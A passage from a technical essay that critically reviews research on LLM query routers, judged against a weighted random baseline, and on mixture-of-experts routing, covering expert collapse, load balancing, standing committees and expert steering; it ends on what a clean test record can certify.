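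The researchers compared each commercial router with one that ignores the query and chooses at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, an expensive one. They set the odds so that the random router's average cost matched the commercial router's. For example, if the cheap model costs $5 per thousand queries and the expensive one $105, sending a random fifth of the queries to the expensive one brings the average cost to $25 per thousand.

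All 14 settings were less accurate than the coin toss, 13 of them by more than the margin of error. The table shows one setting for each router.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 queries | Correct (%) | Difference from the coin toss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1 | −5.5 ± 2.1 |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3 | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5 | −8.8 ± 2.7 |
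| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1 | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0 | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

A coin toss that cost only $10 per thousand queries got 81.2 percent right, more than any router in the table.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the routers, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out less than two weeks before the tests and some routers did not offer it yet. Wang and colleagues ran a second comparison in which the coin toss used only models from the same period as each router's latest update. Five settings were then within the margin of error of the coin toss, and the other nine were still worse. The researchers also picked their two models after testing 26, which many customers couldn't do.

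A weighted coin is about as interpretable as a procedure can be, so these results weaken any defense of opaque routers that rests on accuracy alone. The vLLM router, the most readable of the commercial routers, also came closest to the coin toss in the first comparison. It assigns each query to a category and uses whichever model has been most accurate in that category. A neural network assigns the categories, but the rest of the rule fits in a table of eight rows. However, this router had an advantage over the others because the researchers set it up with their own training questions.

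### Four habits of routers

Wang and colleagues then examined which models the routers had chosen. To see whether harder queries went to stronger models, they compared pairs of queries that differed in difficulty and had gone to models of different ability. Their measure, called gamma, is

(pairs in which the harder query got the stronger model − pairs in which it got the weaker one) / all such pairs.

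The score is 1 if the router always sends the harder query to the stronger model and 0 if difficulty makes no difference. No commercial router scored above 0.20, a pattern the researchers call "difficulty blindness".

In five settings, some routers also tended to send queries that need long answers to cheaper models, even though these queries tend to be harder and would be expected to go to stronger models. Wang and colleagues call this "length reversal".

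Under "semantic matching", a router sends nearly all queries from one source to the same model, so easy arithmetic problems go to the same model as hard ones. Within a single source, most of the routers showed no clear tendency to send harder queries to stronger models. This is easy to understand in OpenRouter's case, because its method classifies the query and favors the models that its customers used most for such tasks in the past seven days. It follows popularity and doesn't predict which model will be right.

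The remaining habit is a poor choice of models, or "roster suboptimality". Orca spread the test queries over 96 models, but even a router that knew exactly how difficult each query was gained at most one percentage point from having more than two models to choose from.

### What the usual tests reward

Routers may have acquired the first three habits because standard tests reward them. Developers usually judge a router by its accuracy at a given cost. Suppose a model with ability a answers a query of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(a − d). Paying for a strong model with ability a instead of a weak one with ability b then raises the chance of a correct answer by

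σ(a − d) − σ(b − d).

With a = 2 and b = 0, the gain is 46 percentage points for a query of difficulty 1. It is only 10 points for an easy query of difficulty −2, which both models will probably get right, or a hard one of difficulty 4, which both will probably get wrong. To get the most correct answers for its budget, a router should therefore send moderately hard queries to the expensive model and leave the hardest to the cheap one.

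Length reversal is worthwhile for a similar reason. Every correct answer counts the same, but long answers cost more. In one simulation, upgrading the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave 59.5 percent accuracy, only 1.6 points below upgrading the hardest fifth, at 1.5 percent of the price.

Wang and colleagues think routers should send the hardest queries to the strongest model anyway, because users would want that. They admit that this is a judgment others may reject. If neither the weakest model nor the strongest can answer a query, sending it to the strongest makes the user pay more for a wrong answer.

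Low gamma is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. A router that upgraded only the middle fifth of queries by difficulty would have a gamma of zero, since half of the remaining queries would be easier and half harder. The low scores show only that the routers don't simply send harder queries to stronger models, whereas the comparison with the coin toss shows that their choices were poor.

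The researchers also built a router that avoids all four habits. It uses the internal activity of another language model to estimate how difficult a query is, and sends the harder ones to Opus 5. This router was no more accurate than the coin toss. When they replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with a much weaker model, even a router given the true difficulty of every query did worse than the coin toss at every budget they tried, by up to 6.4 points. The hardest queries tended to need the longest answers, so sending them to Opus 5 used up the budget quickly.

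Inspection revealed four habits, but correcting three of them hardly changed the accuracy. The final router chose between two models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points behind Opus 5 while costing 96 percent less, so no router could have gained much. The most useful finding for a customer is probably to check the list of models before worrying about how the router picks from it.

### A limit that simple lookup reaches

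Academic routers have similar trouble. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, ignoring cost in the main comparison. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. The best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the "oracle", an ideal router that picks a correct model whenever there is one.

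Nearest neighbors, one of the simplest methods, was among the top three on every benchmark. It converts a query to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar queries in the training data and chooses the model that did best on those. A user can't interpret the numbers, but she can read the old queries that determined the choice. If a question about tax law went to a weak model because the nearest examples were simple sums, she would see the mistake.

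Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. They chose models in nearly the same proportions for hard queries, which few models could answer, as for all queries. But the models that succeeded on hard queries were more varied than the routers' choices. Hard queries made up 14 percent of the researchers' own benchmark and accounted for about 65 percent of the gap to the oracle there.

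Routers with almost equal scores could behave very differently. On one benchmark, two of the leading routers chose different models for as many as 70 percent of queries, yet the typical difference in accuracy was about 0.3 points, because each router succeeded on about as many queries that the other failed. This resembles the disagreement among Rudin's many good models. A customer can tell from the score how many of her queries will get a wrong answer, but not which ones, and switching routers could change the result for many of them.

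More training improved the routers only slightly. The researchers increased the training data from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, used a larger network to represent the queries, and trained the whole system together. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points but were still about 13 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbor router, which got the additional data and the larger network but no further training, matched the average accuracy of those eight.

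The gap to the oracle exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because the oracle gets credit for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. This matters most on the benchmark with the largest gap, which has 112 models. Lu and colleagues checked for luck on their nine-model benchmark by asking each model every question ten times and taking the majority result. About 93 percent of the gap remained. The repetition rules out most one-time luck, but not a model that repeatedly picks the right option for a bad reason.

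*Breaking the Tie* (2026) is more optimistic. It attributes the problem to noisy training labels, since a single success or failure is weak evidence about a model, and proposes learning from results averaged over groups of similar queries. Its router clearly beat the competing methods on tests of mathematics, coding and inference. However, a router that Lu and colleagues tested also averages results in this way, and it did no better than the other leading routers. Lu and colleagues suspect that the query doesn't contain enough information, and suggest giving a router the beginning of each model's answer before it chooses.

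### A router that seemed to sort by length

Looking inside a router can also produce a wrong explanation. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers to choose among four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which have about 2 to 31 billion parameters. A language model graded the answers, and the correct choice for each query was the cheapest model that got full marks. The smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3 percent of the 12,000 general instructions in the training data.

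Three routers chose correctly on 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 percent of 3,000 new instructions. Always choosing the smallest model would have been correct 79.3 percent of the time. Query length was the main influence in an analysis with SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the router sorts queries by length, not difficulty.

Their own checks suggest that it hardly sorts them. Accuracy stayed at 79.3 percent when they replaced the inputs with random numbers, when they shuffled the correct choices in the training data, and when they removed length from the inputs. One router chose too small a model in 621 of its 622 errors.

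Both findings can be true because SHAP explains a router's scores, which may change without changing its choices. Suppose the router gives the smallest model a probability of 0.85 for a short query and 0.70 for a long one. Length fully explains the difference between the two scores, but the router chooses the smallest model both times. An engineer who trusted the SHAP analysis might waste a week finding better measures of length, when the fault was in the training, which rewarded the router for always giving the most common answer.

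Garg and Sagtani also report that the router's accuracy fell from 78.7 percent on general instructions to 39.2 percent on medical exam questions. The router may have behaved the same way on both. The smallest model got full marks on 38.1 percent of the medical questions, and no model did on 3.0 percent. If the score leaves out questions that no model could answer, a router that always chose the smallest model would be correct on 38.1/97.0, or 39.3 percent. The same calculation for the general instructions gives 76.7 percent, close to the reported figure.

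Users are harmed in either case. On the medical questions, the smallest model chose the right option 42.9 percent of the time and the largest 83.3 percent. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The smallest model answered with rickets, the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

A different training objective, which gave the four models equal importance, stopped the router from always choosing the same model and made it use all four. Garg and Sagtani take this as proof that a router can learn the task, but the router learned little about which model to choose. For the four models, it chose correctly in 47, 13, 9 and 55 percent of the cases where each one was the correct choice. That is an average of 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

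The grades were also unreliable. On general-knowledge questions, the largest model chose the right option 82.1 percent of the time when its choice was clear, but the grader gave it full marks on only 58.3 percent. One reason was a length limit that cut off 65 percent of the answers. These grades can't have caused the router's failure, because its training data contained none of those questions. But they would mislead any router trained on them, and its developers could not discover this from a test using the same grader.

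### A router built on readable features

Developers could try to prevent such surprises by giving a router inputs that people understand. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) describes each query by features such as its task type, its difficulty, the number of reasoning steps and the knowledge it requires. A neural network uses these features to predict how useful each of eleven models would be, after subtracting a penalty for cost. The version that ignores cost scored 0.843 on average for quality. GPT-4, the best single model in the set, scored 0.812 at about three times the price, and the oracle scored 0.945.

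These figures look better than those of Lu and colleagues, partly because Agrawal and Gupta removed the queries that no model could answer. Removing them raises the router's and the oracle's scores in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two is safer to compare. LLMRank reached 89.2 percent of the oracle's score, and nearest neighbors reached about 88 percent on the same benchmark, although the two studies used different selections of queries.

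LLMRank does seem to have learned more than which models are good at which kind of test. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best single model scored 0.860 and the router scored 0.914. A router that sent every HellaSwag query to the same model could not have scored above 0.860. The models in this study were older and more uneven than the ones Wang and colleagues used, which left more room for a router to help.

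It is less clear how much the readable features contributed. The network also receives a numerical representation of the query's text, much like those ordinary routers use, and combines it with the features in several steps. Agrawal and Gupta say that the features explain the router's decisions, but they don't report how accurate it is without the features or without the text representation. Replacing the features with random numbers, as Garg and Sagtani did, would be an easy way to find out.

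In the one worked example, the router chose Mixtral, a mid-sized model, for a multiple-choice question about bacteria, and Mixtral answered correctly. The question's features include "cell biology", two reasoning steps and a complexity of 0.40. The accompanying explanation is that the question needs knowledge of biology. This describes the question but would be an equally good reason to choose GPT-4, so it doesn't explain why the router preferred Mixtral.

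A router's structure can also be interpretable. IRT-Router uses a method from educational testing to assign abilities to each model and a difficulty to each query. It was near the bottom in Lu and colleagues' comparison, averaging 72.4 percent accuracy against 77.0 for the best method. The way it represents queries may explain this more than its structure does. On one benchmark, it scored about 80.3 percent with five of the six text representations, as good as almost any other router, but 63.6 percent with the sixth.

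Readable features can still help an engineer find a fault. If LLMRank sends a difficult medical question to a weak model, she can check whether the system marked the question as easy. If it did, she knows which part to repair, although another language model may have produced that rating for reasons she can't see. If the features are all correct, the mistake lies in the neural network, and she can't find it any more easily than she could in any other router.

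## Which experts dominate and what decides the routing

An expert router makes many more choices than a model router because it selects experts for every token in every MoE layer. It can also send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, much like the router that always chose Google's smallest model. The cause is different because an expert router is trained together with its experts.

### How a router collapses

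Only the experts selected for a token contribute to the layer's output, so only they learn from that token. Suppose a layer has four experts and one starts out slightly better than the others. The router learns to give it higher scores, so it processes more tokens, improves further and gets still higher scores. The other three receive few tokens and hardly improve. If nothing interrupts this loop, it may end in router collapse, where the router uses a single expert and most of the model's parameters go unused.

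The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, write it as

α M Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

where M is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the router selects one of four experts for each token. If it uses them equally, every f and every p is 0.25, and the penalty is α × 4 × 4 × 0.0625, or α. If it sends every token to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.7, the penalty is 2.8α. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because it is a count, but it can lower the probabilities. The pressure on each probability is proportional to fᵢ, so it is strongest for the busiest expert.

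A strong penalty can make predictions worse by steering tokens away from their best experts when those experts are overloaded. To avoid this, DeepSeek's developers add a number to each expert's score, which they lower when the expert is overloaded and raise when it is underused. This number affects which experts the router selects, but not the weights on their outputs. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this method with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text.

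Neither method balances the load for each kind of token. A router could use 64 experts equally over a whole training run and still send every question mark to the same six experts. A researcher who looked only at question marks would conclude that six experts dominate the model.

### Standing committees

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that the router favors regardless of subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains such as physics, social science, and business and law, then examined every MoE layer of three models.

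1. Record the router's weights for the experts at the last token of each question.
2. Average the weights within each domain and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token.
4. Among these, select the ones that no other expert beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank across domains.

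They call the selected experts a "standing committee". In the layers they highlight, committees have two to five members and receive up to 70.5 percent of the routing mass. They describe the committees as consistently capturing most of the routing mass, but in their full results the committees do so in only 15 of 90 layers.

| Model | Experts used per token | Average committee share (%) | Largest share (%) | Layers with a share above half |
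|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 26 | 44.0 | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 43 | 70.5 | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 36 | 67.0 | 5 of 48 |

Even the largest share, held by a committee of four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, is less remarkable than it looks. If the router always chose the same six experts and weighted them equally, any four of them would have a 67 percent share. The result mainly shows that the router chose the same experts for different subjects, not that four of the active experts greatly outweighed the other two.

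Wang, Xu and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts contribute equally and close to 1 if a single expert contributes nearly everything. The averages were 0.896 for OLMoE, 0.921 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 for Qwen3. A layer that always used the same k of its E experts equally would have a coefficient of 1 − k/E, which is 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for these models. Qwen3's higher figure is therefore about what we would expect from a model that uses 8 of 128 experts instead of 8 of 64, although Wang, Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that larger pools of experts increase dominance.

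### Looking only at the last token

The router may have chosen the same experts because the token it received was much the same each time. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, for example with "Answer:", whether the question is about chemistry or law. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered using the last token but averaged over whole texts instead, because routing varies a lot with a token's type, part of speech and position.

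In a supplementary test, Wang, Xu and colleagues applied their procedure to 1,000 web texts in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Web texts don't all end in the same words, but the committees were still small, with one to four members. In the 14 layers reported, the committees took an average of 33 percent of the routing mass, compared with 43 percent for the same layers on MMLU. The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't fully explain the concentration.

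However, most of the members were different. The web and MMLU committees shared no experts in six of the 14 layers and exactly one in each of the other eight. Random committees of the same sizes would share an expert in only about one layer, so a few experts do seem to be important for both kinds of text. But "domain-invariant", Wang, Xu and colleagues' description of the committees, is too strong for groups that change this much. The web test also compared groups of languages, so it doesn't show whether committees stay the same across subjects in ordinary prose.

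Committee membership also depended on how many experts the model used per token. When OLMoE used six instead of its usual eight, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that committees handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supply specialist knowledge. They base this on a chart of tokens that repeatedly activate a committee member in at least three domains. "The", "which" and question marks meet this condition, and most technical terms don't. But a chemical symbol, for example, rarely appears in three domains, so it would rarely meet the condition however the router treated it.

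### Removing the committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by masking them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and rescaling the remaining weights. The intact model answered 39 percent of the MMLU questions correctly. Masking the committee reduced this to 12, 9 and 3 percent in the three layers they highlight, and to no more than 19 percent in the others they tested. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to between 33 and 38 percent.

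Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare masking the committee with masking other experts, such as random ones or ones the router uses equally often. Their result, though it looks like strong evidence of dominance, therefore can't show whether the committee is special or whether the model would also fail with other experts masked. Their detailed results give more reason to doubt that the committee dominates.

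| Layer | Experts masked | Share of routing mass (%) | Correct answers after masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 66.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6 | 9 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5 | 7 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1 | 5 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6 | 3 |

Masking experts did more damage in deeper layers, and the damage had little to do with how much routing mass those experts had. Masking one expert in layer 21 did slightly more harm than masking four in layer 19, although the four had more than three times the routing mass.

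Rescaling may have caused some of the damage. When Cheng and colleagues switched off half of this model's experts, rescaling the remaining weights did far more harm than leaving them unchanged. Wang, Xu and colleagues changed only one layer at a time and may have rescaled differently, but rescaling could still have distorted every result in the table.

With the committee in layer 26 masked, the model was right on only about 5 percent of the questions it answered, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. The masking probably disrupted how the model wrote its answers, which would make the test a poor guide to where the model stores knowledge or does its reasoning. Repeating the experiment without rescaling, and with a control group of equally active experts, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

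### One expert in place of six

A few experts can also dominate the processing of a single token. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, studied this in DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of 64 experts per token and also has two shared experts that process every token. They compared a layer's result using only the highest-weighted of the six with its result using all six. In some layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Using one selected expert instead of six raised perplexity by only about 5 percent.

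The similarity is weaker evidence than the perplexity. An MoE layer adds its experts' output to the token's existing representation, and both sides of the comparison include it. Suppose that representation has length 10, and the single expert and the group of six each add a vector of length 1, perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two results is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the added vectors have nothing in common. Perplexity measures the model's predictions, so it isn't inflated in this way. A 5 percent rise in perplexity is small for the loss of five experts, although the two shared experts were still active.

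A single expert can dominate each token without the same few experts dominating the whole model. With 64 experts, for example, every token could depend mainly on one expert, while all 64 had equal shares over a long text. An engineer who wanted to explain one wrong word might then need to examine only one expert per layer, but she might need to examine a completely different set for the next word.

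### Similar states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the geometry of the model's internal states. The router in most MoE models is linear. It stores a list of numbers pₑ for each expert e, and it scores the expert for a token with internal state h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products:

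score of expert e = pₑ · h.

For two tokens with states h₁ and h₂, the expert's scores therefore differ by pₑ · (h₁ − h₂), so if the states are nearly the same, the scores must be too. For an expert with pₑ = (2, −1), a token with state (1, 0.5) gets a score of 1.5, and one with state (1.1, 0.5) gets 1.7.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a token with the very different state (2, 2.5) also gets a score of 1.5. In a real model, different states can get the same scores for all the experts at once, because a state has many more numbers than the layer has experts. With 2,048 numbers and 64 experts, the state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score.

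As this predicts, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five models that tokens with similar states had similar scores, and that tokens with different states sometimes had similar scores too. In their abstract, they call similar states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar routing, but their results support only the claim that they are sufficient.

Similar scores don't always lead to the same selection either, since the last expert selected may score only slightly higher than the next one. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the less important directions from the internal states, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth changed for more than 40 percent of tokens.

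### What load balancing removes

The internal states of different tokens have a lot in common, and this can push them all toward the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write the state of token i as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the part that all tokens share and ξᵢ is the token's own part, which averages out to zero over many tokens. Let sₑ = pₑ · μ be what the shared part adds to expert e's score, and let s̄ be the average of these numbers over all E experts. If the scores are small, the router's average probability for expert e is approximately

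(1/E)(1 + sₑ − s̄).

With three experts and shared contributions of 0.3, 0 and 0, the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages are equal only if the shared part adds the same amount to every expert's score. Such an addition changes neither the order of the scores nor the probabilities, so a perfectly balanced router selects experts by how the tokens differ, and what the tokens have in common has no effect.

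Real training also rewards good predictions, so the effect should be only partial. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty. Tokens' states became more alike in later layers, but after layer 11 their router scores did not, because the router gave less weight to the shared direction. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which had no such penalty, showed no suppression of the shared direction. However, the difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because both models also used a different optimization method and Trinity Mini's states didn't become more alike.

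This account offers a simple explanation for standing committees. If a model's internal states are similar at the end of every multiple-choice prompt, a linear router will send those tokens to similar experts. The committee would then reflect the similarity of the prompts more than the knowledge stored in its experts. It could also form in a model with a perfectly balanced load across experts, since the last tokens of exam questions are a tiny part of the training text. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that load balancing may work against a model's natural tendency to centralize, but the committees they found don't show this conflict.

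*Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) deals with the shared part more directly. Its router keeps a running average of the layer's internal states and scores each expert by how much better it matches the token than that average. This made routing follow linguistic structure more closely and raised average accuracy on nine reasoning tests by 0.67 to 1.77 percentage points, with about 3 percent more parameters.

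### Why routing is hard to read

Routing reflects the subject at a coarse level. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that passages from the same collection had more similar internal states, and were routed to more similar experts, than passages drawn from a mathematics collection and the general web. The routing of a single question or answer is harder to interpret.

One test ran solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 different language models through three MoE models. For each solution, the test identified the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of expert use. Overlap is the number of experts that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. Two solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of about 60 percent, which was no higher than the overlap between two solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to the same problem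 by the same model overlapped much more.

The test compares how one MoE model routes different authors' texts, and it shows that the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem does. It doesn't show that different MoE models solve a problem with different experts. The result still makes it harder to find a "geometry expert" by watching which experts become active on geometry problems. But the comparison lacks pairs of solutions that differ in both problem and author. If the experts used for such pairs overlapped by only 40 percent, both the problem and the author would clearly have an effect.

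Routing during the prompt also poorly predicts routing during the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, or the same problem in two languages. In every pair, the two prompts used nearly the same experts. Once the model began to write, the similarity remained high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts did not predict which would happen.

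The most extreme example was gpt-oss-20b, which activated nearly the same experts in its later layers when reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then used a single paragraph to identify the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and removed the rest. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but its loss on answers rose much more. An engineer who tested only on prompts might delete experts that the model needs for its answers.

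Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the later layers are already preparing the first words of the answer, which in gpt-oss are almost the same for every prompt. Removing the standard formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first didn't show it. The same explanation might apply to the committees on MMLU, where the answer is always one of the same four letters, whatever the subject.

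Even a full record of the routing doesn't show which neurons matter inside an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the most important neurons for nine domains. If domains differed only in routing, the neurons inside an expert would have the same order of importance in every domain. The important neurons overlapped less between domains than this would allow, so an expert also uses different neurons for different subjects, which fits the evidence that one expert can do several unrelated jobs.

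### Whether the choice of route matters

Routing is hard to interpret, but a model's performance may depend little on whether the routing is learned. In 2021, Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert. A simple version divides the token's number by the number of experts and uses the remainder, so with 64 experts, token 5,123 goes to expert 3. Models with hash routing performed about as well as models with the learned routers of the time.

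Hash routing is fully interpretable as a procedure, since anyone can look up which expert a word will go to, but the lookup doesn't show what the expert does with the word. Hash routing also ignores context, so it would send "apple" to the same expert in a recipe and in a computer program. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b used much the same experts for "apple" in both contexts in the first layer, but that the experts differed more in later layers. This may be why *DeepSeek-V4* uses hash routing only in the first few layers.

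Ternovtsii and Bilak compared routers more systematically in small models of 76 to 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Most of the models had 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Their main router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. They tried five layouts. One selected 12 experts at once, while another selected four in each of three rounds and updated the token between rounds. The others varied the number of rounds by layer, changed how each round placed the token, or multiplied the experts' output by a learned number.

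They trained each layout three times, and all 15 perplexities fell between 33.93 and 34.72. Every pair of layouts was equivalent to within about 1 point in a statistical test. The other results in the table come from single runs.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Linear router | 32.76 |
| Direction-based router with as many parameters as the linear one | 33.14 |
| Five layouts with a smaller direction-based router | 33.93–34.72 |
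| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Direction-based router with random, frozen expert positions | 35.03 |
| Fixed hash | 36.04 |

Geometry helps explain why random positions did so well. A router that compares directions sends tokens with similar states to similar experts, even if nobody trained the experts' positions. Each expert then receives a fairly consistent group of tokens and can learn to process them.

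Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the layout of the routing doesn't determine quality, and their evidence for these five layouts is good. But the model without experts scored 34.49, in the middle of the range for the five layouts, so the experts added very little in this setting. If choosing experts well brings only a small gain, the layouts can't differ much in quality, so their similar scores don't show that routing hardly matters. The hash model did worse than the model without experts, so whether experts helped at all here depended on the router. A larger router also helped, as did the design by Xiros and colleagues.

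Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared the experts from two training runs of the same layout. They matched each expert in one run with the expert in the other that promoted the most similar set of 20 words. These best matches had an average overlap of about 0.15, or roughly five shared words. They describe this as 500 times the random level, but that level is for a single random pair. The best of 1,024 random pairs would typically share one word, so a fairer comparison is about five to one. Experts in different runs do develop related roles, but a list of expert labels for one model would be of little use after the developers retrained it.

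### Steering individual experts

Two layouts can divide work among experts differently and perform equally well, even if individual experts matter in both and sending inputs to the wrong ones would cause problems. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested whether individual experts matter by intervening on them in the same small models.

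One expert promoted words about time, such as "before" and "earlier". Moving tokens toward this expert's position in the routing space makes the router more likely to select it. On prompts that already suggested such words, this raised the words' probability from 0.17 to 0.49. The median increase over 44 varied prompts was 321 percent. But moving a token changes the scores of all the experts in the layer, so this expert may not have caused the whole effect.

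Blocking or rewriting an expert is a more specific test. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent, and blocking another lowered that of place names by 23 percent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak also blocked random experts as a control and nothing changed, but a model that uses 12 of 1,024 experts would rarely have selected a random one anyway. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompt would have been a fairer control.

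Rewriting the output of the expert for place names gave clearer evidence. This cut the probability of place names by 46 percent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak could also steer a model with an ordinary linear router, though they first had to run test prompts through the model to find the right experts. Each expert in these models can add only one fixed pattern to the token's state, in varying amounts. Full-sized experts can do much more, and even among these tiny ones, only about 15 percent had a single clear theme.

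Bandarkar and colleagues intervened in much larger models. They had found that the models use different experts for different languages in the early and late layers, but similar ones in the middle. When a model understood a language well, its routing in the middle layers was closer to its routing for English. They suspected that the models sometimes do badly in other languages because they don't use the experts they use for the same task in English.

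To test this, they looked for experts that the router selected much more often for English mathematics problems than for general text. In gpt-oss-20b, they required a difference of 30 percentage points and found nine such experts in the middle layers. They then raised these experts' scores, or forced the router to select them, while the model solved problems in other languages. They did the same for medicine.

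| Model | Mathematics, before and after (%) | Medicine, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

The six figures are averages over 10 languages for mathematics and 14 for medicine, and all of them improved, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Bandarkar and colleagues give two different results for Qwen3's mathematics score in Bengali. They illustrate the method with a rise from 77.6 to 82.4 percent, but their detailed results show a rise to only 79.6 percent. On a test of 250 problems, the first rise equals 12 more correct answers and the second equals five. The smaller rise is closer to the gains in other languages, though Qwen3's score in Thai fell by 4.4 points.

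Bandarkar and colleagues chose the experts, the layers and the strength of the intervention separately for each model, which may have inflated the gains. But accuracy fell when they steered the router in slightly different layers, and random interventions generally made the models worse. These comparisons, which the masking experiment on standing committees lacked, make it much more likely that the chosen experts help with mathematics.

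Bandarkar and colleagues also found that, at the same threshold of 30 points, the experts for mathematics and medicine were entirely separate from those for particular languages. This is compatible with the doubts of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick because the finding is based on averages over large collections of text. An expert can be much more active in mathematics on average without reliably indicating that a particular passage is mathematical.

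An average score can be enough to reveal a fault without showing how to fix it. gpt-oss-20b originally solved 89.6 percent of the mathematics problems in English but 52.4 percent in Swahili. Comparing the routing suggested a cause, and steering nine experts raised the Swahili score to 62.0 percent, the largest gain for any language. This closed about a quarter of the gap without retraining the model, but the rest remains unexplained.

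## Whether a good record holds under new conditions

A user who had tested gpt-oss-20b's mathematics only in English would have badly overestimated its accuracy in Swahili. Anyone who relies on an aggregate's record assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. Even when they do, a perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### What a clean record certifies

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and testers see no failure in n independent tests. A system with that failure rate would produce such a clean run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is therefore the solution of

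(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A system that answers a million queries a day could still fail on a thousand of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

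The tests also have to be independent. If testers reword 30 questions a hundred times each, they have 3,000 results but perhaps only 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent.

The bound covers only cases from the same source as the tests. Suppose the tests left out a kind of query that makes up 5 percent of future queries. The system could get all of these wrong, so its overall failure rate could be 5.1 percent, and more tests from the old source would hardly lower that figure. A router that nearly always chose Google's smallest model looked acceptable because it was tested on general instructions, and then failed on medical questions. Hedge's regret bound helps little here, because even the best member may fail on the new cases.

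### Members that no record can separate

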